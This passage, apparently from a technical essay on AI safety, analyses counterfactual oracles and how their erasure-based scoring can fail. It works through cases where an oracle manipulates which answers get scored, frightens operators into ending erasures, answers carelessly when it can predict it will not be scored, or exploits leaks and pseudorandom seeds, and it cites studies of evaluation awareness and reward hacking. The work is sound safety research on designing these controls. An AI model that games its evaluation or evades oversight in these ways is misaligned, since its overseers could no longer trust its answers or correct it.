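With the company's numbers, suppose the oracle answers 6 and the alternative is 10.5. If people read the answer, the change raises profit from 7.8 to 10.5, but the reward stays at zero. If the answer is hidden, profit is 6 either way. For the ordinary oracle, the corresponding change lowered the reward from 0 to −7.29.

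The calculation doesn't assume that the erasure and the outcome share no causes. If the machine hides answers mostly in bad years for business, the oracle's forecasts will be too low, but the oracle still gains nothing by influencing profits. In any bad year, a hidden forecast still has no effect on profits, and a published one still gets zero reward.

The calculation relied on the answer having no influence on E. Without that assumption, the alternative answer could have changed how the coin landed. W(a′) could then be the outcome of a forecast that people read, even in an episode where the machine hid the actual forecast and scored it. Substituting W(a′) for the actual outcome could change the score, so an influence on the erasure can create a control incentive on the outcome as well as on the erasure.

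Published answers still affect profits, so the outcome still meets Carey's test for an impact incentive. Heitzig proposes an oracle that reports a range, for people who want a forecast that accounts for its effect on readers. For this company, the range would run from 6, the profit without a forecast, to 10.5, the self-fulfilling value.

### Which premise supports which conclusion

The argument has two conclusions: the oracle has no control incentive, and its answer is correct for the unread world. These conclusions rest on different premises.

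| Premise | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Answers that people read earn a fixed reward | No control incentive on the outcome when E = 0 |
| Hidden answers do not affect the outcome | No control incentive on the outcome when E = 1, and a fixed target for the oracle to predict |
| The answer does not influence the erasure | No control incentive on the erasure, and permission to judge the two cases separately |
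| The scoring rule is strictly proper | The best answer is the average outcome in hidden episodes |
| Every question has some chance of erasure | The oracle has a reason to prefer that answer to others |
| The erasure shares no cause with the outcome | Hidden episodes are representative, so the answer describes the unread world |
| The oracle has no advance knowledge of the erasure | People read the same answer that the machine would have scored |

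The first three rows are enough to remove the control incentives, but the answer's correctness depends on all seven. Throughout, the oracle is assumed to maximise its reward within the episode.

The last row shows that an oracle without a control incentive is not necessarily honest. If the oracle knew that people were about to read its answer, every answer would earn zero reward. It would then have no reason to manipulate anyone, but also no reason to be honest, so it could give any answer.

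The fixed reward for read answers can be any constant, not just zero, without changing the ranking of answers, provided the answer cannot influence the erasure. If it can, the size of the constant matters, because the oracle may then favour answers that make erasure more or less likely.

### Letting the erasure rate depend on the question

A parentless E is sufficient for the result but not necessary. Designers may have good reason to hide some answers less often than others. Hiding a forecast of next month's profits does little harm, but hiding a warning that a bank is about to fail could do a lot. If the erasure rate varies with the question, Q must be a parent of E in the diagram.

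The derivation still works when the erasure rate depends on the question. The first factor in step 2 becomes ε(q), which is the same for every answer to that question, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. Both formulas in step 5 already hold the question fixed. Only chance then decides whether the machine hides the answer, so the episodes with hidden answers are still representative of all episodes with that question, even if people tend to ask about companies that already look weak. There is still no arrow from A to E, so the check for a control incentive doesn't change.

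None of the three papers on the oracle states this weaker condition, but it follows directly from the derivation. In full, it requires that:

- the answer does not influence the erasure;
- among episodes with the same question, the erasure is independent of everything else that affects the outcome;
- ε(q) is above zero for every question that people might ask.

Randomised trials allow the same freedom. Suppose a weighted coin, rather than the doctors, had assigned the drug to most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones. Comparing treated and untreated patients within each severity group would then have been fair, but comparing all treated patients with all untreated ones would still have been misleading.

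The condition also has a close counterpart in the study of missing data. In every episode where people read the answer, the unread outcome W* is missing from the records. Mathur and colleagues describe a standard condition for handling such gaps, which is that the variables with gaps must be independent of whether they are missing, given the variables that are always recorded. For the oracle, the question is always recorded, W* has gaps, and E determines where they are. Mathur and colleagues also assume that a complete record is possible whatever values the variables take. The corresponding requirement for the oracle is that every question has some chance of erasure.

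Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a training scheme with a similar requirement. The designers label a random subset of the cases a system handles and train the system on that subset. Any case may be chosen, and the designers choose only after the system has made its decision.

Varying the erasure rate can still bias averages taken over pooled data. Suppose people ask equally often about two companies. One earns 6 without a forecast, and the machine hides 10% of the answers about it. The other earns 2, and the machine hides 1%. Profits average 5.64 across the hidden episodes, although the two companies' average profit without a forecast is 4. If the oracle's input identifies the company, it will still answer 6 and 2, which are both correct. If the input doesn't distinguish the companies, it will answer 5.64 for both.

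The oracle must therefore see whatever determines the erasure rate. If the rate depends on who is asking, and the oracle sees only the text of the question, the hidden episodes may again be unrepresentative. For example, executives might ask mostly in good years and have their answers hidden less often than other people's.

If designers set the erasure rate to zero for emergencies so that a warning always gets through, every answer to an emergency question gets a reward of zero, and the reward gives the oracle no reason to prefer the truth. A trained system might still answer honestly out of habits it acquired on other questions, but that would depend on how it generalises.

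## Checking whether the answer can influence the erasure

The derivation assumed that the answer has no effect on whether the machine hides it. To see what depends on this assumption, add an arrow from A to E to the five-node diagram. It creates two new paths:

> A → E → R
>
> A → E → W → R

Both paths pass through E, so the graphical criterion now allows a control incentive on the erasure. Step 1 of the derivation multiplies an answer's average score by its chance of erasure. If that chance depends on the answer, the oracle may do best by giving a less accurate answer that the machine hides more often.

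### How the scale of the score changes the best answer

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. The machine hides an honest answer 1% of the time and an alarming answer 10% of the time. When hidden, the honest answer scores 0.9 on average and the alarming one scores 0.2. There is also an answer that the machine never hides. The last column gives the expected rewards if the designers subtract 1 from every score.

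| Answer | Chance of erasure | Average score if hidden | Expected reward | Expected reward after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1% | 0.9 | 0.009 | −0.001 |
| Alarming | 10% | 0.2 | 0.020 | −0.08 |
| Never hidden | 0% | none | 0 | 0 |

The alarming answer scores highest on the original scale, although it is much less accurate. After the subtraction, the honest answer scores higher than the alarming one, but the answer that is never hidden scores higher than both.

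Applying the definition of a control incentive confirms the diagnosis. If the oracle still gives the alarming answer, but the machine hides it only when it would have hidden the honest one, the expected reward falls from 0.020 to 0.002. The oracle therefore gains from its influence on the erasure, E.

With a constant erasure rate of 1%, the honest answer has an expected score of 0.009 and the alarming one 0.002. Subtracting 1 from each score before weighting by the erasure rate changes these to −0.001 and −0.008. The honest answer has the higher expected score in both cases, and the choice of answer doesn't affect the chance of being scored.

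The reason is a line of algebra. Write p(a) for the chance that the machine hides answer a, and s(a) for its average score when hidden. Adding a constant c to every score changes the expected reward to

p(a) × (s(a) + c) = p(a) × s(a) + c × p(a).

The last term rewards erasure if c is positive and penalises it if c is negative. If p(a) is the same for every answer, so is this term, and it cannot change how the answers rank. Adding a constant to the score is therefore harmless only if the answer cannot affect the erasure rate.

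The squared-error score, −(W − A)², is never positive, so having an answer erased and scored can never be better for the oracle than having it released, which scores zero. When nobody sees a forecast, the company's profit averages 6 with a variance of 4. An honest forecast therefore scores −4 on average if hidden, and its expected score is −0.04 at an erasure rate of 1%. Now suppose the staff release every forecast below 1, regardless of the coin flip, because they consider such warnings too urgent to hide. A forecast of 0 then always scores exactly zero, which is higher than the honest forecast's expected score. The lenders read it, call in their loans and ruin the company. The ordinary oracle made the same forecast because the ruin made profits easier to predict, but this oracle gains nothing from the ruin and makes the forecast only to avoid being scored.

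The oracle in the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues scores 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. If its best answer has an 80% chance of being correct, its average score is 0.6, which rewards making erasure more likely. If the next question is harder and the best answer has a 30% chance, the average is −0.4, and the same rule rewards making erasure less likely.

Designers could look for a constant that works, but they would need to know the scores and erasure rates in advance to find it, and a different question would need a different constant. In the table's example, after subtracting 0.5, the honest answer gets 0.004, the alarming one gets −0.03 and the third gets zero, so the honest answer comes out highest.

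Armstrong's 2010 proposal, "utility indifference", addresses a similar problem for AI systems that people may want to shut down. As *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes it, a system that shuts down should receive whatever reward it would have expected if it had kept running. The equivalent for the oracle is a reward of 0.9 for every answer that people read, since an honest answer earns 0.9 when hidden. An honest answer then earns 0.9 on average and the alarming one 0.83, but the answer that is never hidden also earns 0.9, so the honest answer only ties with it. If the reward for read answers is set slightly too high, the answer that is never hidden earns more than the honest one. The 2017 paper finds its own naive version of the compensation similarly brittle, because the system can still have a reason to avoid situations in which people could shut it down.

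### Where the arrow comes from in practice

The most obvious source of influence is a member of staff who reads an answer and overrules the coin toss. Staff might release a warning that was meant to be hidden, or hold back an offensive answer that was meant to be released. If the system then scores whatever ends up hidden, the answer influences the erasure through their decision.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give an example with the same structure. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands that mark guests as old enough to drink, and later serves at the bar. Half the guests are too young, and the robot judges age correctly from appearance two times in three. A human checks a random 1% of guests, corrects any wrong wristband and penalises the robot by 1. The robot earns 1 for serving a drink to a guest with a wristband. If it gives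 wristbands only to guests who look old enough, it earns about 0.50 per guest. If it gives one to everybody, it earns 0.99. The designers made the reward depend on the wristbands but let the robot choose who gets them. An oracle is in the same position if the wording of its answer determines whether it is scored.

Automatic filters can have the same effect without any human judgement. Suppose a filter blocks answers that look dangerous, and the system treats a blocked answer as an erased one. The oracle then gains by tripping the filter if scores are positive, and by finding wording that gets past it if they are negative.

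In the design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, people see every answer that isn't erased as a result of the coin toss. A cautious user might prefer to run automated tests on an answer before choosing whether to receive it. This may add an arrow from A to E, depending on the order of events and the reward for a refused answer. Let f(a) be the chance that the user refuses answer a after the tests, and ε the chance that the coin toss leads to erasure.

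| Procedure | Chance that answer a earns a score | Arrow from A to E? |
|---|---|---|
| The system scores refused answers as well as those the coin hides | ε + (1 − ε) × f(a) | Yes |
| The tests come before the coin, and refused answers earn zero without a toss | ε × (1 − f(a)) | Yes |
| The coin comes first, and the user tests only the answers it has released; refused answers earn zero | ε | No |

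The second procedure is unsafe if scores are negative. An answer that always fails the tests is never scored, so it gets zero and does better than the honest answer. This flaw is easy to miss because a refused answer gets the same zero as an answer that people read.

#### Length limits and crashes

An answer can influence whether it is scored even when no person makes that decision. For example, it may run over a length limit or contain a character that crashes the scoring program, and the system may then drop it without a score.

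Language model training provides evidence on this. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained to solve mathematics problems under a limit of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A response that hit the limit was cut off before its final answer and earned zero reward. The report gives the expected reward as the probability that a response is not cut off multiplied by the accuracy of the responses that finish, the same kind of product as in step 1.

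At the start, the limit cut off about 40% of responses. Over the first 100 training steps, accuracy across all responses rose but accuracy among finished responses fell sharply, so the improvement came mainly from fewer cut-offs. Training raised the chance of earning a score before it improved the answers, and this required no planning by the model. *PAEC* (2026) reports a similar decline in cut-offs from a starting level of about 10%.

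The Skywork team also tried leaving cut-off responses out of the learning signal. In one version, finished responses became more accurate, but the share of cut-offs rose and overall accuracy fell. A likely explanation is that cut-offs were no longer penalised while wrong final answers still were. The never-hidden answer has the same advantage when scores are negative. However, *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that leaving out over-long responses made a model's responses longer under a limit of 20,000 tokens but shorter under one of 8,000.

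For an oracle, the simplest remedy is to give a hidden answer the worst possible score if the machine cannot process it. The fault then affects the reward through the arrow from A to R, which was already in the diagram, and E stays at 1. This requires a score with a lower limit, so squared error needs a cap, for example by restricting both forecasts and recorded profits to a fixed range. Crashes unrelated to the answer do no harm under this rule, because they lower every answer's expected score in the same way. Skywork's final procedure similarly kept the score of zero, the worst on its scale, for cut-off responses. The first stage of training shortened the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with comparable accuracy on a mathematics test.

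### Separating the coin from the filter

Designers don't have to give up filters to remove the arrow. They have to stop the filter from deciding what earns a score. Let F stand for the filter's decision, whether a program or a person makes it. The procedure is:

1. A coin sets E without any access to the answer.
2. If E = 1, the machine stores the answer and scores it, even if the filter would have blocked it.
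3. If E = 0, the answer earns zero. Only then does the filter decide whether the asker may see it.

In the diagram, this removes the arrow from A to E and adds the node F:

> Q ⇢ A → F → W → R
>
> A → W
>
> A → R
>
> Q → R
>
> E → W
>
> E → R

No path leads from A to E, so soundness rules out a control incentive on the erasure. The filter does lie on a path from the answer to the reward, A → F → W → R, so the analyst has to check it by hand, as with the outcome. If E = 1, nobody reads the answer, so the filter's decision makes no difference to the outcome. If E = 0, the reward is zero in any case. The oracle gains nothing by tripping the filter or by evading it. (This assumes that the filter sends no alert about a hidden answer, which would be a leak.)

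The opening example can arise if a coin hides 1% of all answers and a filter blocks one in eleven of the remaining alarming ones, so that 10% of alarming answers are hidden in total. Under the new procedure, the filter still blocks the same share, but an answer is scored only if the coin hides it. The honest answer therefore earns more on average than the alarming one, 0.009 against 0.002, or −0.001 against −0.008 if 1 is subtracted from every score.

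If operators add blocked answers to the scored episodes, they restore the arrow from A to E. They will be tempted to do so because erasures are rare and each one deprives them of an answer. A blocked answer seems to provide another erasure without further loss, since nobody read it and its accuracy will eventually be known.

The repair works for answers that staff want to withhold, but not for answers that the coin has hidden and staff want to release. If the released answer keeps its score, the oracle can gain from the answer's effects on readers. If the answer earns zero instead, its content has influenced the erasure. Neither rule is safe, so an erasure must be final. Anyone who thinks some warnings are too important to hide has to lower the erasure rate for the question before the oracle answers it.

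Staff can still switch the system off in response to an answer they have read, because that answer's reward is already set at zero and the shutdown cannot change it. But they should still finish scoring earlier, hidden answers. Otherwise, the answer they read could prevent an earlier one from being scored.

If the filter has to stay involved in scoring, the designers can instead divide each score by the chance that the machine would hide that answer. The honest answer then earns 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.01 = 0.9 on average, and the alarming one 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 0.2. But this works only if the designers know this chance for every possible answer and it is never zero. They might know it for a program with a built-in random draw, but they are unlikely to know it for a tired reviewer.

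### Answers that change later erasure rates

Even if an answer cannot affect its own erasure, it can affect later ones. After a frightening forecast, managers may decide that hiding answers about this company is too risky and end the erasures. Writing the episode as a subscript, the path is

> A₁ → E₂ → R₂.

If the oracle maximises only R₁, the reward in its own episode, this path gives it no incentive, because the path doesn't end at R₁. The managers' decision is then a side effect that changes the rate for the next episode. The change is the same whatever the oracle answers in that episode, so the honest answer there is still the best one.

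This changes if the oracle also counts later rewards. Take the company with a variance of 4 again, with an erasure rate of 1% and 100 questions still to come. Each honest answer loses the oracle 0.04 on average, so together they lose it 4. Suppose a forecast of 0 would frighten the managers into ending erasures if they read it. This forecast has an expected loss of 0.40 in its own episode, which is 0.36 more than an honest answer, but it has a 99% chance of being read and so avoiding the later loss of 4. The oracle would gain about 3.6 on average by giving it.

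Participants in the discussion of Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) disagreed about whether training could produce such an oracle. One commenter imagined an algorithm that scrambles a model's parameters after every failure and leaves them alone after every success. A model must keep succeeding to survive for long, so the algorithm favours models that make their own future tasks easier. The commenter later withdrew the argument for common algorithms such as gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to improve its current score, but maintained it for evolutionary ones. Another participant replied that most algorithms in use optimise reward within an episode, at least roughly. A third objected that a model might still learn to care about later episodes if that was the simplest way to do well in training.

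Designers can reduce the risk by fixing the erasure rates for a long period before the first question. An answer that frightens the managers would then not change the rates until the period ends. This precaution is useful even if designers expect training to produce an oracle that ignores later episodes, because they give up little more than some flexibility.

### Rigging and influence in reward learning

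The condition on the erasure is a special case of a condition on any event that determines an agent's reward. In their indifference paper, Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows, at every stage of the agent's interaction with the world. They prove that an agent whose reward is constant whenever an unriggable event happens behaves exactly like an agent that considers the event impossible. For the oracle, the event is that people read its answer. A fixed reward for read answers makes the oracle behave as if nobody would ever read one, but the proof fails if the oracle can affect how likely people are to read its answer.

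The paper's repair for the concert robot is similar to its repair for the oracle. The robot's rewards count only for guests whom the human checks, and the robot cannot influence which guests those are. It then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that have to learn what their reward is while already pursuing it. In its example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises, and banking pays better. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learning process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

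In one of the paper's experiments, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but a simulated agent gets the most credit by never asking. Until it asks, the learning process gives equal weight to both careers, so the agent collects the banker's money and is credited with 4.9. It earns −0.1 by the standard the parents would have set, when it could have earned 0.9. An oracle that finds an answer the machine never scores avoids evaluation in a similar way.

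A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward is determined by facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. The paper illustrates this with a reward written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever someone will write there in an hour can write the message itself. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by writing the message. Armstrong and colleagues class the counterfactual oracle as a version of this second design.

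The difference between the two conditions matters because an agent can sometimes manipulate a process without changing the rate. In the paper's chess example, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

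An oracle could face a similar problem. Suppose a company earns 4 or 8 with equal probability when nobody sees a forecast, so the honest forecast is 6 and scores −4. Reviewers must hide exactly 1% of forecasts of each size. They prefer to hide forecasts that agree with the newspapers, because they think nobody will miss them, and the newspapers can tell a good year from a bad one. The reviewers then hide a forecast of 8 in 2% of good years and never in bad ones. The erasure rate is 1% for every forecast, but a forecast of 8 is always right when it receives a score, so it scores higher than the honest forecast.

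The analyst must therefore check whether the machine would have hidden the same episodes if the oracle had answered differently. Checking only that every answer has the same chance of erasure would be enough if the reviewers' choices were unrelated to profits, but here the state of the economy influences both.

Armstrong and Gorman point out in *Counterfactual control incentives* that a future random event avoids these difficulties because it is independent of everything the AI decides now. Human discretion lacks this independence. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The oracle's designers therefore have to settle the erasure rates, the treatment of faulty answers and the limits on staff overrides before anyone asks a question.

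## Checking for causes the erasure shares with the outcome or with the oracle's information

Even if the answer cannot influence the erasure, something else may influence both the erasure and the outcome, and then the oracle's forecasts will be wrong. The oracle may also be able to predict the erasure, and then its reward gives it no reason to be accurate when people will read the answer. The graphical criterion detects neither fault, because it follows directed paths that start at the answer and a shared cause adds no such path. The analyst therefore has to check whether the source of each arrow into E also influences the outcome or the oracle's information.

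A design can have one fault without the other. Suppose a machine hides an answer whenever the stock market falls sharply the next day. Hardly anyone can predict such falls, but they tend to come in bad times for companies, so the hidden episodes are unrepresentative. A machine that hides every hundredth answer has no such connection with the economy, but an oracle that can count can predict which answers people will read.

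### A cause shared with the outcome

Suppose a bank asks an oracle how likely a borrower is to default. The probability is 5% in calm times and 40% in a crisis, and there is a crisis 20% of the time. The oracle sees the loan application but not the state of the economy, so the right answer is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%.

The bank's staff set the erasure rate according to the news. They hide 2% of answers in calm periods but only 0.5% in crises, when they can least afford to lose one. Writing C for the state of the economy, this adds two arrows to the diagram:

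> C → E
>
> C → W

Out of 100,000 questions, 80,000 come in calm periods, and the machine hides 1,600 of the answers. The other 20,000 come in crises, and it hides 100 of those answers. Of the 1,700 borrowers whose answers are hidden, 80 default in calm periods and 40 in crises. That is 120 out of 1,700, so the answer with the highest average reward is about 7%. Under squared error, answering 7% scores −0.0656 on average when the answer is hidden, while the correct answer of 12% scores −0.0680.

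This is selection bias, since calm periods make up 80% of all episodes but 94% of the scored ones. Conditioning on E = 1 keeps the 94% share, whereas the intervention do(E = 1) would cut the arrow from C to E and restore the 80% share. In the derivation of the best answer, only step 5 fails.

The size of the error follows from a short formula:

best-rewarded answer − right answer = covariance of erasure rate and default probability ÷ average erasure rate.

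Here that is −0.00084 ÷ 0.017, or about −4.9 percentage points. Dividing both erasure rates by ten leaves the result unchanged, because only their ratio matters. Collecting more hidden episodes doesn't help either, since the oracle would only learn the 7% figure more precisely.

| Erasure rate in crises, relative to calm periods | Best-rewarded answer |
|---|---|
| Zero | 5% |
| One quarter | 7.1% |
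| One half | 8.9% |
| Equal | 12% |
| Double | 16.7% |
| Four times | 22.5% |

As in the earlier example of erasures in bad years, the oracle has no control incentive on the outcome within a single episode, because its answer doesn't affect the toss. It answers 7% because that is the most accurate forecast for the scored episodes. The error can still do harm, because a bank with 10,000 such loans would prepare for about 700 defaults and face 1,200 on average.

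An oracle that counted later rewards could still gain by helping to cause a crisis, since that would change later erasure rates.

### When the oracle's knowledge repairs the answer

If the oracle knows whether there is a crisis, it correctly answers 5% in calm times and 40% in crises. Everitt and colleagues give the general rule, called d-separation. Among cases where a shared cause has the same known value, it no longer makes its effects correlate. The same applies to a variable in the middle of a chain. The reward also encourages the oracle to use its knowledge of whether there is a crisis, which would cut its average loss by about a tenth.

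As with rates that depend on the question, the oracle only needs to see whatever determines the erasure rate. Suppose the staff set the rate according to a published index of market stress. If the oracle sees the same reading of the index before it answers, the hidden episodes with that reading are representative of all episodes with that reading, even if the index predicts crises poorly.

Giving the oracle a different indicator does not solve the problem, even if the indicator is fairly accurate. Suppose the staff know the true state of the economy, while the oracle has only a newspaper that reports a crisis in 90% of crises and 10% of calm periods. When the newspaper reports a crisis, the right answer is 29%, but the best-rewarded answer is 18%. The gap is more than 11 points, compared with 5 points for an oracle with no newspaper.

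Selection can also occur after a fair toss. Suppose the scoring system drops an episode if the company publishes no accounts, and companies that fail often publish none. Whether an episode earns a score then depends on both the toss and the outcome. By the same rule from Everitt and colleagues, selecting cases by a common effect can correlate causes that were otherwise independent. The scored episodes will contain too few failures, and the oracle's predictions will be too optimistic. To prevent this, the designers can decide in advance what value to record when accounts are missing.

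### Erasures the oracle can predict

Let S stand for something that helps to determine the erasure and that the oracle can observe, such as a schedule, the internal state of a random-number generator or the type of question:

> S → E
>
> S ⇢ A

The reward gives an oracle no incentive to be accurate when the oracle knows that E = 0. With the machine that hides every hundredth answer, this is true of the 99 answers in every 100 that people read. Only the hidden answer is scored, so the oracle's scores could be perfect even though the reward did nothing to keep the published answers honest.

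Partial predictability is less damaging in theory. If the oracle's information lowers the chance of erasure from 1% to 0.01% but is unrelated to the outcome, the honest answer still has the highest expected reward. But the expected reward for accuracy is then so small that a slight preference for something else can outweigh it.

Take the company that earns 6 if nobody sees a forecast. Suppose training has left the oracle with a faint preference for optimism, worth 0.01 for every unit by which a published forecast exceeds 6. Let p be the chance of erasure given everything the oracle knows. A forecast of 6 + d gains 0.01 × d × (1 − p) from the preference and loses p × d² in accuracy, so the best exaggeration is

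d = 0.01 × (1 − p) / 2p.

| Chance of erasure, given what the oracle knows | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.045 |
| 1% | 6.495 |
| 0.01% | about 56 |
| Zero | no upper limit |

The erasure rate makes a large difference here, whereas any rate above zero worked the same for an oracle that cares only about its score. This is a reason to avoid very low rates as well as predictable ones.

Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an observation incentive on a variable if observing it before deciding would raise the highest expected reward the agent can get. Their graphical test allows an observation incentive on the erasure, E, because E has an arrow into the reward. But if the coin is fair and the score is all that counts, the oracle gains nothing by learning in advance whether an erasure is coming. It already gives the answer that would score best if hidden, and if people read the answer,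 nothing it writes affects the reward.

This changes if the designers penalise the oracle for resources it uses to improve accuracy, such as computing time. Even if the penalty is small, an oracle that could predict the toss would reduce it by computing carefully only for the answers that will be scored. The penalty therefore gives the oracle an incentive to look for patterns in the erasures.

An oracle might also believe in a pattern that doesn't exist. Everitt and colleagues note that incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on reality. Training will tend to correct such a belief, because the oracle will sometimes answer carelessly and get a bad score. A true belief that E = 0 never leads to a bad score, so training doesn't correct the careless answers that result from it.

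### Trained networks and inputs without feedback

An ideal reward-maximiser that knows E = 0 is indifferent between all answers, but a trained network still produces a particular one, which depends on how its training on other inputs generalises. In the experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, for example, the network learned only from hidden episodes. If something in the input had marked the episodes that were not hidden, the network would have received no feedback on its response to that mark.

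A forecaster with two adjustable parameters, b and k, shows how arbitrary the result can be. It predicts b + k × flag, where the flag indicates whether the answer will stay hidden. The company earns 6 in every episode in which the answer stays hidden. Both parameters start at zero, and gradient descent adjusts them with the same learning rate.

- If the flag is 1 for hidden answers, training always moves b and k together, and both end at 3. The hidden forecast is 3 + 3 = 6, but the published forecast is 3.
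- If the flag is 0 for hidden answers, training moves only b, which ends at 6. The published forecast is also 6.

Both cases use the same data and learning algorithm, so a programmer's arbitrary choice of code decides whether the published forecast is right. Large networks are harder to predict. Bengio and colleagues say the quick judgements of neural networks may be incoherent and brittle on inputs unlike their training data.

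Current language models are already fairly good at a related task, telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or deployment. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Superficial cues had some effect. The model that had written a deployment transcript accounted for about 11% of the variance in how test-like the transcript seemed.

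Developers can't rely on a model to mention what it has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activations of the models it examined differ between evaluation and deployment, but that more than 93.9% of the responses from each of six models gave no verbal sign of this. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions".

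These findings don't show that a model could predict a fair coin. Tests and real conversations differ in content, whereas a counterfactual oracle gives its hidden and published answers to the same stream of questions. Arbital's article on counterfactual oversight, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argues for random selection on the grounds that if the learner can't predict the selection, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the rest.

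Designers lose this protection if they fill the scored episodes with specially written questions whose answers they already know, or if hidden questions arrive in a different format.

### What randomised trials show about predictable assignment

Medical researchers have long experience of both faults. Cox (2004) recounts that the statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1926 and 1935 that randomisation can support conclusions about the effects of treatments without special assumptions, but this benefit depends on how researchers carry out the randomisation. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, requires that the sequence of assignments be unpredictable and that the people who enrol patients not learn the next assignment in advance.

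Under the guideline's definition, assignment is random only if each participant has a known probability of receiving each treatment and an unpredictable chance process decides which one they get. Alternating between treatments or assigning them by birth date or hospital number doesn't qualify. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the new drug can wait for a patient who seems likely to benefit.

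An oracle's staff could do something similar. If they know that the machine will hide the next answer, they may ask something trivial and save the important question for later. The machine would then never hide an answer to an important question, even if the official erasure rate was 1% for every question. An oracle that could recognise important questions would have no reason to answer them accurately.

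Trials often assign patients in blocks to keep the groups equal in size. In a block of eight, for example, four patients get each treatment. Anyone who discovers the block size can work out some later assignments. The guideline cites a study of 179 unblinded trials in which small blocks were associated with subversion of the assignment.

A designer might similarly want the machine to hide exactly one answer in every hundred, at a random position. But once it has hidden that answer, people will certainly read the rest of that hundred. An average of 49.5 episodes in every hundred come after the hidden one, so an oracle that can keep count would know that E = 0 about half the time. Independent tosses avoid this, but the number of erasures then varies from one hundred to the next.

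Poor randomisation has a modest measured effect in medical trials. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a systematic review, found that trials with inadequate or unclear sequence generation exaggerated treatment effects by 7% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 14%. Some of these trials may have randomised properly but described it badly. The 7% figure is also a poor guide to the size of the error in oracles, since the bank's error was two fifths of the right answer.

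### The order of answering and tossing

Everitt and colleagues have the operators flip the coin after submitting the question, but don't specify whether the oracle has answered by then. Storing the answer before flipping the coin is safer, because if the coin's result already exists while the oracle is working, it might leak, for example through a file on the same computer. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, describes the equivalent problem with sealed envelopes, which people can sometimes read against a light or open and reseal. It recommends concealing each assignment until it is irreversible.

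The tossing device must still have no access to the answer, and tossing late helps little if the result was already predictable. Ordinary software produces pseudorandom numbers, which look random but are calculated by a fixed rule from a starting value, the seed. An oracle with the rule and the seed could calculate every future toss.

Sometimes past outputs are enough to predict the next one. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) showed that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can learn to predict a simple family of generators with up to 2³² internal states, even when the parameters are unfamiliar. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, had similar success with small versions of a harder family, which includes the default generator of the numerical library NumPy. In one test on a simpler generator with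 2¹⁶ states, a network was given only one bit of each output, much as an oracle might see only whether each past answer was scored, and it reached 95% accuracy by the 256th output.

The real NumPy generator is far larger, with 2¹²⁸ states. Tao and Barkeshli found that the number of outputs a network had to see grew with half the square root of the number of states, which for NumPy would be about nine billion billion outputs. A leaked seed is therefore a more realistic danger than such pattern-finding, although a more capable system might find a shortcut.

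Cryptographic generators are designed to resist prediction, but their security depends on assumptions about which calculations are hard. Christiano doubts that researchers would ever need one to choose training cases. That seems reasonable for present systems, but Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle. Devices that measure physical noise after the machine has stored the answer are cheap and don't depend on any calculation being hard.

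| Step | What it removes from the diagram | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Store the answer before the toss | Any information link from E to A | Earlier causes of E that the oracle can observe, such as a schedule or a seed |
| Toss with a physical source, at a rate fixed in advance for each question | The arrows into E from the economy, the schedule and the seed | An arrow from Q to E, if the rate differs between questions |
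| Give every question a rate above zero | No arrow, but no question can now reveal that E = 0 | A weak incentive wherever the rate is very low |

Using a separate physical source for each oracle doesn't settle whether several oracles can influence one another's outcomes, which needs its own check.

The last step in the table matters even for a system that reasons about erasure but receives no reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that any probability could appear valid if a hypothetical scenario is inconsistent with an AI's training data. An erasure the system knows to be impossible is such a scenario.

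An erasure rate just above zero meets the mathematical requirement but may provide no feedback in practice. A bank that asks ten emergency questions a year and hides one answer in 10,000 will wait an average of 1,000 years for its first scored answer.

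## Checking whether a hidden answer can still affect the outcome

Isolating the coin that decides which answers the machine hides does not ensure that those answers stay hidden. Step 3 of the derivation assumed that the arrow A → W has no effect when E = 1. If a hidden answer still reaches someone who can act on it, the oracle's reward depends on an outcome it has influenced, even if the coin was fair.

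### Leaks

Hidden answers can leak in ordinary ways, for example when an engineer opens a log to look for a fault. Even if nobody reads the answer, operators may learn something about it from how long the oracle took or how much it wrote. If the machine publishes a running score before W is settled, anyone who knows the interim accounts can calculate two possible forecasts from the squared error.

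Suppose people end up reading a share λ of the scored answers. For the company that earns 6 without a forecast, the expected score of a forecast a is then

−(1 − λ)(6 − a)² − λ(4.2 − 0.4a)².

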